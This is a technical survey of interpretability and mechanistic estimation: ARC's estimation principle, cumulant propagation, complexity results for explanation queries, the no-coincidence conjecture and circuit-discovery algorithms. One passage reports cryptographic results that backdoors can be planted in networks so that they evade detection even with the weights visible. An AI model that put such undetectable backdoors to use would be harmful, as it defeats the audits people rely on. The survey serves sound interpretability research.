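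- It takes at most a constant factor more time than 1/ε² forward passes.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the output over x (also averaged over contexts).
- It is mechanistic.

The average of 1/ε² random runs has the maximum expected squared error that the second condition allows. With ε = 0.01, the estimator may use about as much computation as 10,000 runs and must be at least as accurate as their average.

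The explanation, which ARC also calls advice, supplies facts like the one about the clauses. It would be in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and people might not be able to understand it. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could just state it. The context prevents this, because 100 bits of context give 2¹⁰⁰ averages, too many to list.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, in which an algorithm follows the network's training and builds the explanation as the weights change. This algorithm may take at most a constant factor more time than the training. If it took exactly as long, producing a network with its explanation would take twice as much computation as producing the network alone.

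### What would refute the principle

The principle covers every architecture, so a single counterexample would refute it. This would be an architecture for which every mechanistic estimator does worse than sampling on some setting of the weights, no matter which explanation of the permitted length the estimator is given. Nobody could currently prove that they had found one, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". This is a serious gap. Ordinary sampling already meets the conditions on time and error, so only the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic makes the conjecture interesting.

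ARC's informal rule excludes some methods, including sampling. Suppose an explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0, and an estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2ⁿ because it has learned only about those 100 inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs that explanation to give the right answer. ARC calls the general form of this expectation the no-coincidence principle, and the computational no-coincidence conjecture is a formal version of it.

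In practice, mechanistic methods have done better on random problems than on structured ones. *Competing with sampling* reports methods that match sampling on several problems with random instances, including estimating how many solutions a random formula has. Exact counting is hard for such formulas in the worst case, but a random formula has little structure that an estimator could miss. According to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which it must identify structure and pass it to an estimator, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

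The same overview explains why ARC wants to watch networks during training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, full access to the finished network would not help explain it, but a record of how the weights came about might.

### Wide networks with random weights

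The clearest success for mechanistic estimation so far is on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study MLPs with L hidden layers of n neurons each and no biases. They draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their algorithm uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs without running the network.

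A small example shows the idea and the main difficulty:

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₁)  
output = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

A weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is itself Gaussian. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the ReLU of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ averages 0.399σ. So h₁ averages 1.99, h₂ averages 0.40, and h₁ − 2h₂ averages 1.20, all exact apart from rounding.

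The last ReLU is harder because h₁ − 2h₂ is not Gaussian, so its average after the ReLU depends on the shape of its distribution. We can calculate its standard deviation, which is 2.51. If we treat it as Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, the estimated average output is 1.71. The true average is 1.42, so the estimate is about 20% too high.

Wu and colleagues correct such errors by tracking more than means and standard deviations. They use cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. First-order cumulants are the means of the neurons, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how a distribution differs from a Gaussian. For example, the third-order cumulant of a single neuron measures how lopsided its distribution is.

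The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to some order K:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Every variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
2. At each layer of weights, it calculates the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the layer below. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each ReLU, it replaces the function with a series of polynomials chosen to suit the mean and variance of the incoming value (a Hermite expansion). It uses the first terms of a long formula to calculate the new cumulants, and the omitted terms cause an error.
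4. After the last layer, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated average outputs.

In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so the sums are closer to Gaussian than in the example and the omitted terms matter less. The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, and its higher powers shrink quickly as the network gets wider. But a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink, so Wu and colleagues use a separate, more precise calculation for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

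Tracking more cumulants takes more computation. With 256 neurons in a layer, there are about 17 million ordered combinations of three neurons, each with its own third-order cumulant. A compressed representation reduces the computation for the higher orders by a factor of about n, which makes the algorithm faster than sampling. To reach a mean squared error of about ε², cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

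Wu and colleagues prove this for networks of fixed depth as the width grows, if the tolerance is small enough (ε² at most around 1/n²) and the activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, but they expect the proof to extend to it. The guarantee is an average over random weights, so unlike a formal proof of an accuracy bound, it does not limit the error for a particular network.

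The theory gives no minimum network width, so the researchers tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer and obtained reference answers from 2³⁴ random runs. The table compares the compressed versions of the algorithm with sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Mean squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
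| 8 | Larger once the algorithm tracks fourth-order cumulants |

For rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. For probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million, the mechanistic estimate had a relative error of less than 30%. Sampling would need roughly six million runs to match it. The mechanistic estimate beat every other method they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below the one-in-5,700 limit for sampling.

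### Where the method fails

Depth is the method's main weakness on random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ. If so, doubling the number of layers, L, multiplies the error by eight when K = 3. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when depth grows without limit, or when width is fixed and the required precision keeps increasing. Their code often takes longer to run than sampling even when it performs fewer operations, because they did not optimise it for real hardware.

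The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, launched a competition in May 2026 to find better methods. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that existing methods "break down as the depth grows". The first networks had eight layers of 256 neurons. A later phase used 32 layers, according to a Substack post by jamesrahenry. AIcrowd's rules give each entry about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per network, enough for about 32,000 runs of the eight-layer version. Entries can use any method, including sampling, so the contest also tests ARC's expectation that the best ones will be mechanistic. The organisers scheduled the results for 1 October 2026.

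Training creates a bigger problem than depth. In a random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the information about how the activations are distributed. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The result covers the network before training, and the missing step would update the estimator's advice about which high-order cumulants to track each time training changes the weights.

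Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The algorithm's estimates are differentiable, so they could adjust the small network's weights to reduce the estimated loss without running either network. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with the same amount of computation per step, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the small network's weights stopped being random. This kind of training is appealing because a rare, dangerous output could affect the estimated loss even if it never occurred during training.

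### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

To see how far mechanistic estimation is from handling trained networks, the Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny ones. They have 8 to 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks. The most closely studied group consists of recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update the same set of neurons after each. These networks find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

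ARC counts a network as explained when someone can estimate its accuracy mechanistically, and scores these estimates in two ways. The first compares an estimate's squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. The second, called surprise accounting, measures in bits how unlikely the facts used in the explanation were, then adds the surprise that remains about the accuracy given the explanation. An explanation counts as complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

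| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Fully |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version of the smallest network by hand. After the network reads x₀ and x₁, its two neurons contain ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is x₀ − x₁. The first position therefore has the higher score exactly when x₀ is smaller.

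The trained network does nearly the same thing. Its scores are linear within each of several wedge-shaped regions of inputs, and ARC checked each one. In two of the regions, the weights on x₀ and x₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network gives the wrong answer when the two numbers are almost equal. The geometry of this set of inputs gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need about 1.3 million runs to estimate the rate to within 10%. The surprise is about 40 bits, 22 of which come from the near-equality of the weights in those two regions. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection in training.

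Checking regions one by one does not work for larger networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions in the 432-parameter network. One neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero, if none was positive), and another stores how much the latest number exceeds that maximum. Three more neurons use these values to calculate other maximums, two of which leave out one of the recent numbers. Maximums that leave out a number are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC extended the idea to a handmade 22-neuron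 network, which is 99% accurate.

Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade one. Even its descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and nobody has worked out how the errors affect the answers. ARC therefore has no good mechanistic estimate of the 95.3% accuracy. Sampling estimates it to within about 0.2 percentage points after 10,000 runs, which take an ordinary computer a fraction of a second.

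ARC has published this as an open challenge and would consider it a major breakthrough if a method matched sampling on the 432-parameter network. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so a proposed method has to work on many variants of the network, which ARC suggests making by adding random noise to the weights.

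## How the cost depends on the kind of network

Most of the hardness results so far concern MLPs, and the same question can be easy for a different kind of model. Researchers often say that decision trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but they rarely define the comparison. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes a definition that does not depend on human judgement. For a given query, one family of models is more interpretable than another if the query belongs to a lower complexity class for the first family.

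### Three questions about a decision

Their queries concern a model's inputs, whereas circuit queries concern its neurons. Suppose a model with binary inputs accepts (1) or rejects (0) loan applications. A rejected applicant might ask how little she would have to change to be accepted, which of her answers were enough to cause the rejection, or what share of applicants with her income the model accepts. The formal versions are:

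- **Minimum change:** given an input x and a limit k, can we change the output by flipping at most k of the values in x?
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** given x and k, are there at most k values in x that fix the output, whatever the other values are?
- **Counting completions:** given values for some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest produce the output 1?

The first and third questions are easy for decision diagrams. A decision diagram tests one input at a time and follows a branch according to its value until it reaches an output. Barceló and colleagues study diagrams in which no path tests the same input twice. A decision tree is a diagram of this kind whose branches never rejoin.

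The diagram in the table outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1. The last two columns give the answers to the queries for the part of the diagram that starts at each node.

| Node | Tests | If 0, go to | If 1, go to | Share of inputs with output 1 | Flips needed from (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | x₁ | a | b | 1/2 | 2 |
| a | x₂ | output 0 | c | 1/4 | 2 |
| b | x₂ | c | output 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
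| c | x₃ | output 0 | output 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

We fill in these columns from the bottom. Half of the inputs that reach c produce a 1. At a, half of the inputs lead to 0 and the other half lead to c, so the share is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The root's share is the average of the shares at a and b, which is 1/2, or four of the eight inputs. For the flips, we can go from the root to a without a flip and then make two, or flip x₁ to reach b and then make one more. Either route takes two flips.

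Each column takes one short calculation per node, so a diagram with a million nodes takes about a million steps, even if it has hundreds of inputs. This works because no path tests an input twice. If one did, the calculation might flip that input at one node and use its original value at another.

An MLP does not allow this shortcut. In the example of Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan, every pair except Cara and Dan is acquainted. Suppose the network has one input per person and one neuron per acquainted pair. Each neuron computes ReLU(1 − p − q), where p and q are the inputs for its two people, and is active only if both are 0. The network outputs 1 if all five pair neurons are inactive, and 0 otherwise.

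On the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. To change it, we have to flip the input of at least one person in every acquainted pair. Flipping Ann's and Ben's inputs is enough, but flipping only one input is not. The minimum change query on such networks is therefore the same problem as VERTEX COVER, which is NP-complete. This network is a simplified version of the one in Barceló and colleagues' proof, which is built from logic gates. The number of inputs that produce a 1 is the number of groups that include someone from every acquainted pair. There are six such groups out of 16 here, but counting them in general is #P-complete.

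If we work upwards through the MLP as we did through the diagram, we run into the same problem as with the 3-SAT clauses in the previous section. The pair neurons share inputs, so treating them as independent gives 24% instead of the true 37.5%. To get the exact answer, we have to track which activations occur together, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. In a diagram, each input follows a single path, so the shares add up.

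Translating the MLP into a diagram first would not help, because no fast program can do that for every MLP if P ≠ NP. Such a program would make the minimum change query easy for MLPs too.

### A ranking that depends on the question

Barceló and colleagues also analysed perceptrons, which are linear models that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The table includes a fourth query, which is whether a given set of values is a sufficient reason.

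| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Complete for the second level |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Perceptrons are easy to explain because we can sort their inputs by influence. Suppose a perceptron outputs 1 when 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃ − 1 is zero or more. On (1, 1, 0), this score is 5. Flipping x₁ lowers it by 4, x₃ by 3 and x₂ by 2. If we flip the most influential inputs first, the score falls to 1 and then to −2, so changing the output takes at least two flips. The same order gives the minimum sufficient reason. With x₁ fixed at 1, the lowest possible score is 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, so x₁ alone guarantees the output.

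Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision diagrams, and even for decision trees, which people often consider the most transparent models. The path an input takes always gives a sufficient reason, but it may be longer than necessary. On (1, 0, 1), the diagram above tests all three inputs, although x₁ and x₃ alone determine the output. The shortest reason may combine tests from many branches, so we can't find it from a single path.

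Counting is hard for perceptrons only if the weights have many digits. With 1,000 inputs and whole-number weights between −100 and 100, there are at most 100,001 possible totals. A program can add one input at a time and record how many combinations give each total, which takes about 100 million additions. Barceló and colleagues also show that a fast algorithm can approximate the count for any perceptron as closely as the user likes, but that under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can do this for MLPs.

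The ranking therefore confirms that MLPs are the hardest of the three families to explain, but it doesn't fix the order of trees and linear models. It also doesn't measure how easily a person can follow the result. A linear model with 10,000 inputs may have a sufficient reason of 4,000 values, which a computer can find quickly but is too long for a person to follow. Barceló and colleagues accept this and present their measure as a formal counterpart to common beliefs about interpretability, not as a definition of it.

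Barceló and colleagues found no difference between shallow and deep MLPs using ordinary complexity classes, because all the queries they studied are already hard with a few layers. One of these, the minimum change query, is to decide whether flipping at most a given number of input bits can change the network's output. When they treated that number as a separate parameter, they proved that the query is strictly harder for MLPs with 36 layers than for MLPs with six. This result depends on a conjecture about parameterized complexity classes and applies only to weights with a limited number of digits. Queries can still be hard for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues later proved that finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard even for MLPs with one hidden layer.

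### Models built from simple parts

A generalized additive model applies a separate function to each input and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + β₂f₂(x₂) + … + βₖfₖ(xₖ)

An additive classifier outputs 1 if its score is zero or more. Many researchers regard additive models as interpretable because we can plot each function by itself. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that the computation needed to explain these models depends on which values the inputs can take and which functions the model uses.

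| Possible input values | Functions | Minimum change | Minimum sufficient reason | Whether an input is redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short list | Any | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Many discrete values | Smooth curves | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Many discrete values | Neural networks or tree ensembles | NP-complete | coNP-hard | coNP-complete |
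| Continuous | Smooth curves | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Continuous | Neural networks or tree ensembles | NP-complete | coNP-hard | coNP-complete |

If a model has 20 inputs with ten possible values each, we can find the highest and lowest contribution of every input with 200 evaluations, then sort the inputs by influence, as with a perceptron. An input that is a number with 100 binary digits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, too many to list. If its contribution is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, we can still find the lowest value, because a formula gives the lowest point of each piece. But if a neural network computes the contribution, finding the lowest value requires the kind of search that verifiers carry out.

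An input is redundant if changing it never changes the model's classification. When the model's score is a sum of smooth curves, this is easier to check with continuous inputs than with discrete ones. With continuous inputs, the contributions of the other inputs can add up to any value between their minimum and maximum, so we only have to check whether that range comes close enough to the threshold for the input to matter. Discrete inputs allow only certain totals, and finding whether any is close enough to the threshold can take an exponential search.

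Additive models cannot represent interactions between inputs. For example, no additive classifier can compute "exclusive or". The scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) always have the same sum as the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), because both sums include the value of each input's function at 0 and at 1 once. "Exclusive or" would require the first two scores to be zero or more and the other two to be negative, which would make the sums unequal.

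Combining a few simple models into an ensemble, which takes a vote among them, can also make explanations much harder to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that the minimum change query takes polynomial time for a single decision tree but is NP-complete for an ensemble of trees. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete for a single tree and rises to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy for an ensemble. Both queries stay hard even if every model in the ensemble has a small fixed size.

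The number of models also matters, but its effect depends on their type. Two linear models are enough to make explanations intractable. For example, suppose one model outputs 1 if a weighted total is at least 16, the other outputs 1 if the total is at most 16, and the ensemble outputs 1 only if both do. Finding an input for which the ensemble outputs 1 means choosing weights that add up to exactly 16. This is easy by hand with the weights 3, 5, 8 and 13, but the general problem is NP-complete when the numbers have many digits.

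Several kinds of explanation remain manageable to compute for a small number of decision trees. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, and every input that reaches a given combination gets the same votes, so a program can check all the combinations. With 100 such trees there could be 10²⁰⁰ combinations, so this method does not work for a typical random forest.

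### Explanations for realistic inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for every setting of the other inputs, and most of those settings may be unrealistic. Suppose a decision tree labels small pictures as the digit 0 or 1, and we want a set of pixels that guarantees the label 0. A set that works for every real picture of a digit could still fail because of a single meaningless pattern in the remaining pixels.

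*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) analyses a common way to exclude unrealistic inputs, which is to train a second model, called a detector, to recognise realistic ones. Without a detector, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal sufficient reason for a decision tree's answer, meaning a sufficient set of pixels from which none can be removed. With a neural network as the detector, this becomes NP-hard. Showing that a set of pixels is not sufficient now requires a picture with the same values for those pixels that the tree labels differently and the detector accepts, and finding an input that a network accepts is the reachability problem.

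An explanation for realistic inputs covers fewer cases but can take more computation. The computation stays modest if a decision tree can serve as the detector, because two trees combine into one of manageable size. But Amir and colleagues point out that telling real pictures from all other patterns of pixels may be much harder than telling 0 from 1, and may need a far more expressive model. A researcher could avoid the detector by testing the tree on a dataset of realistic pictures, but the explanation would be reliable only for those pictures.

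### Are trained networks worst cases?

All these classifications describe the worst case. The proofs use networks that encode arbitrary formulas or records of acquaintances, which nobody would train a network to do. The networks people want to understand might be much easier to analyze.

Experience with SAT solvers supports this objection. SAT is NP-complete, but solvers regularly handle very large formulas from hardware and software design. One likely reason is that these formulas describe many loosely connected parts, so choosing values for a few variables quickly determines many others. The verifiers' success on the ACAS Xu networks is similar evidence.

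Training could also favour networks with a regular structure. It changes the weights in small steps, each of which must improve the results at least slightly. No such series of steps leads to a function like MD5, which is useless until every part is right. A network that learns gradually may be more likely to contain parts that each do something useful, and such parts should be easier to find.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuit queries easy, such as redundancy, which makes sufficient circuits easier to find. But they argue that experiments so far suggest otherwise. Different methods of finding circuits often give different results for the same behaviour, the circuits sometimes fail to reproduce what the network does, and the methods' performance varies widely between tasks and settings.

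These mixed results are weak evidence about the difficulty of the problem, because a search can also give poor results when the method is crude or when researchers disagree about what counts as a good circuit. Stronger evidence would come from computing the true minimum circuits of small trained networks, for instance with a SAT solver, and measuring how the computation grows with network size. The growth might also differ between queries, because redundancy makes it harder to find the neurons whose removal would stop a behaviour, as in the OR gate.

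Adolfi and colleagues also argue, without relying on these experiments, that even if trained networks have a helpful structure, researchers must describe it before they can design an algorithm that uses it and has guaranteed results. For example, because the structure of the digit classifier that Simas studied was known, comparing the leaves of its decision tree replaced 4.3 billion runs.

Symmetry can help in a similar way. If a network has 100 binary inputs and we can prove that its output depends only on how many of them are 1, then 101 forward passes are enough to determine its output on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. But Simas notes that finding and validating such structure is additional work, and proves that checking whether a single input is unnecessary is coNP-complete when all we have is a compact circuit. Symmetries in trained networks are often only approximate, as in the small networks of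 the AlgZoo collection, so a proof also has to bound the effect of the deviations.

The argument from training also assumes that whoever trained the network did not deliberately hide behaviour in it. Cryptographic results, including those in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), show that for some kinds of network a trainer can plant behaviour that no efficient test can reliably detect, even with all the weights visible.

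### Whether there is always a structure to find

Before searching for the structure behind a network's behaviour, we might want to know whether it must exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked a similar question about numbers. Nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for any digit to appear more often than the others. The underlying idea, which Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, is that anything that looks like an outrageous coincidence should have a reason.

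The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) gives an example of a real pattern that looks like a coincidence. Prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians can explain informally why, as the principle predicts, but their only proof relies on unproven conjectures.

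ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture applies the principle to reversible circuits, which are built from logic gates and never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

For a random circuit, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if no input ending in n zeros produced an output ending in n zeros. If n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too, so we would expect about 1,000 such cases. If the outputs behave like independent random strings, the probability of finding none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

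The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every circuit C with the property P, there is some advice π, of a length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice explains why the circuit has property P. Without the second condition, V could accept everything. V does not have to check a proof of P, which may be too long to use as advice because checking P is a coNP problem. V may also accept some circuits that lack P. The conjecture requires only a short reason why the circuit is not a typical random one.

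If the conjecture is true, then for every circuit with this surprising property there is an explanation that, given as advice, would let a fast program recognise the circuit as unusual. The conjecture does not imply that this advice can be found quickly, so an auditor might still have to search for longer than any computer can run. The program might also accept an explanation for a circuit that lacks the property. If the conjecture is false, some circuits have the property for no reason that a fast program could recognise. Mechanistic estimates, which rely on such explanations, might then miss the property even with the best possible advice. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which presents the conjecture as ARC formulated it in 2023, calls ARC's belief in it "at least partly load-bearing" for the organisation's research agenda.

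Scrambling a circuit that has the property for a simple reason does not by itself give a counterexample, because the advice could contain the original circuit and every choice made during the scrambling. The verifier would then repeat the scrambling, confirm that it produces C, and check the simple reason. A counterexample needs a circuit for which no such history exists.

The conjecture is difficult to refute because if someone showed that a particular circuit has the property, their argument might itself serve as the missing explanation. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, replied to comments on the conjecture that this difficulty applies only to constructive proofs. A mathematician might prove that every verifier misses some circuit without being able to identify one. Neyman also reports experiments with small reversible circuits, generated in a way a commenter had suggested, in which the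 structure that gave them the property was immediately visible. These experiments give the conjecture only limited support, because small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to see.

The conjecture is also about logic gates and one artificial property, and may not carry over to neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random networks that could replace the random circuits. Judging whether something is a coincidence requires knowing how likely it was, which is easiest when a network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They proved that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over standard Gaussian inputs. ReLU averages 0.399, so it meets this condition only after that constant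 is subtracted. The result makes it possible to pose the conjecture for neural networks, but does not show that it is true for them.

Another forum post, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, argues that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture, together with a plausible assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. If so, proving the weakened version could help establish the stronger ones, and refuting a stronger version would cast doubt on the weakened one or on the assumption.

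### Networks that explain their own answers

Instead of searching for structure after training, developers can train a network so that certain questions about it become easier.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, show that the smallest sufficient reasons in ordinary networks are hard even to approximate. The whole input is always a sufficient reason, and with n inputs it is at most n times larger than the smallest one. They prove that guaranteeing a noticeably better factor, such as n⁰·⁹⁹, is NP-hard if the inputs outside the reason are replaced with fixed or random values. If the reason has to hold for all values of those inputs within some distance of the original, guaranteeing a factor noticeably below √n is harder still, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

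They therefore train the network to produce a reason together with its answer. The network has a second set of outputs, with a number between 0 and 1 for each input value. Training repeats these steps:

1. The network processes an input and gives an answer and a score for each input value.
2. The program keeps the values with scores above a threshold and replaces the rest.
3. The network processes this masked input.
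4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce a sum of three penalties: one for a wrong answer in the first step, one for a different answer in the third, and one for high scores.

The third penalty pushes the network towards short reasons, and the second keeps them from being too short to support the answer. The replacement values may be fixed, random, or chosen by an attack designed to change the answer.

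The trained network outputs its answer and its reason in a single forward pass. An ordinary search that removes one value at a time would need at least 3,072 passes for a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture. Training takes more computation because every example requires a second pass through the network, and the version with attacks needs several further passes to find the most damaging replacement values. Bassan and colleagues report that, in tests on image and language classifiers, the networks produced short and faithful reasons much more efficiently than methods applied after training, with comparable accuracy.

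Training rewards the network for giving short, sufficient reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular reason will be short or sufficient. Checking a reason against every possible replacement is as hard as before.

A reason can also pass the test without being informative. The network receives the whole picture before it selects which pixels to keep, so it could in principle learn a code, such as keeping the top-left corner for dogs and the bottom-right corner for cats. The masked picture would produce the same answer as the original, even though those corners contain no information about the animal. Using random or adversarially chosen replacement values makes such a code harder to learn, because the network can no longer easily distinguish the pixels the program kept from the ones it replaced.

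### Networks with few connections

A self-explaining network identifies which inputs matter, but not how it uses them. Developers can make the internal circuits easier to find by limiting the connections between neurons. In 2025, OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero and each neuron takes input from only a few others. Sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand but the models less capable. Increasing the models' size improved this trade-off.

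Finding small circuits is NP-hard in the worst case even when most of the network's weights are zero. The clique network that Adolfi and colleagues used to prove NP-hardness is sparse. With 1,000 people, each pair neuron takes input from only two of the 1,000 person neurons, so 99.8% of the weights in that layer are zero.

Limiting the connections per neuron provably reduces the computation needed when the network is also shallow. If every neuron reads at most three others and there are four layers of connections, the output depends on at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 units, however wide the network is. At 1,000 forward passes a second, testing every group of five of these units would take about two days, while testing every group of five among 1,000 units would take 260 years. But the limit roughly triples with each further layer. With 12 layers it is about 800,000 units, too many to search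 exhaustively even for small groups, so researchers working on deep sparse networks still need approximate methods.

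## Approximate circuit search and what it costs

No fast algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit even close to the smallest possible, so researchers working on language models use programs that look for a circuit that is small compared with the model and behaves much like it on a set of prompts. Most of these programs treat attention heads and MLP layers as units and choose which connections between them, called edges, to keep. Each unit in a transformer can take input from every earlier one, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of units. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small.

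The programs need pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, like those for noising and denoising, and a metric, such as how much higher the right answer scores than the wrong one. A program removes an edge by patching it, which gives the receiving unit the sender's activation from the corrupted prompt while every other unit still gets the clean one.

### Patching every edge

The most direct method is to patch one edge, run the model on the clean prompt, record how far the metric falls, restore the edge, and repeat for every other edge. The edges with the largest effects form the circuit. With 30,000 edges and one pair of prompts, this takes 30,000 forward passes, plus two to record the normal activations. At 1,000 passes a second, that is 30 seconds for one pair and over eight hours for 1,000 pairs.

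*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, left out any method that ran for more than a week. Exhaustive patching finished within that limit only on GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the two smallest of the benchmark's four language models.

Each effect is exact, but only for changing one edge at a time. Both edges into an OR gate therefore score zero, and the circuit omits the gate.

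### Greedy removal

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, does not restore an edge that seems unimportant. It works like this:

1. Start with the whole model and a threshold τ.
2. Go through the units from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into a unit, remove the edge and measure how far the circuit's predictions now are from the model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
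4. If the divergence has grown by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.

In the OR gate, ACDC removes the first edge it tests because the second is enough, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. The resulting circuit works, but the order of the tests determines which edge it contains.

ACDC takes about as many forward passes as exhaustive patching, one per edge for each pair of prompts. The tests also must run one after another, because each depends on the earlier removals. The threshold τ applies to each removal separately, so a thousand removals that each fall slightly below it can add up to a large change.

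In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Other results depended heavily on the settings, and Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC "is not robust". On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it patched in corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it patched in zeros. On another task, changing the metric made the results worse, and in one case so did the order in which ACDC tested the edges.

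### Estimating every effect from one slope

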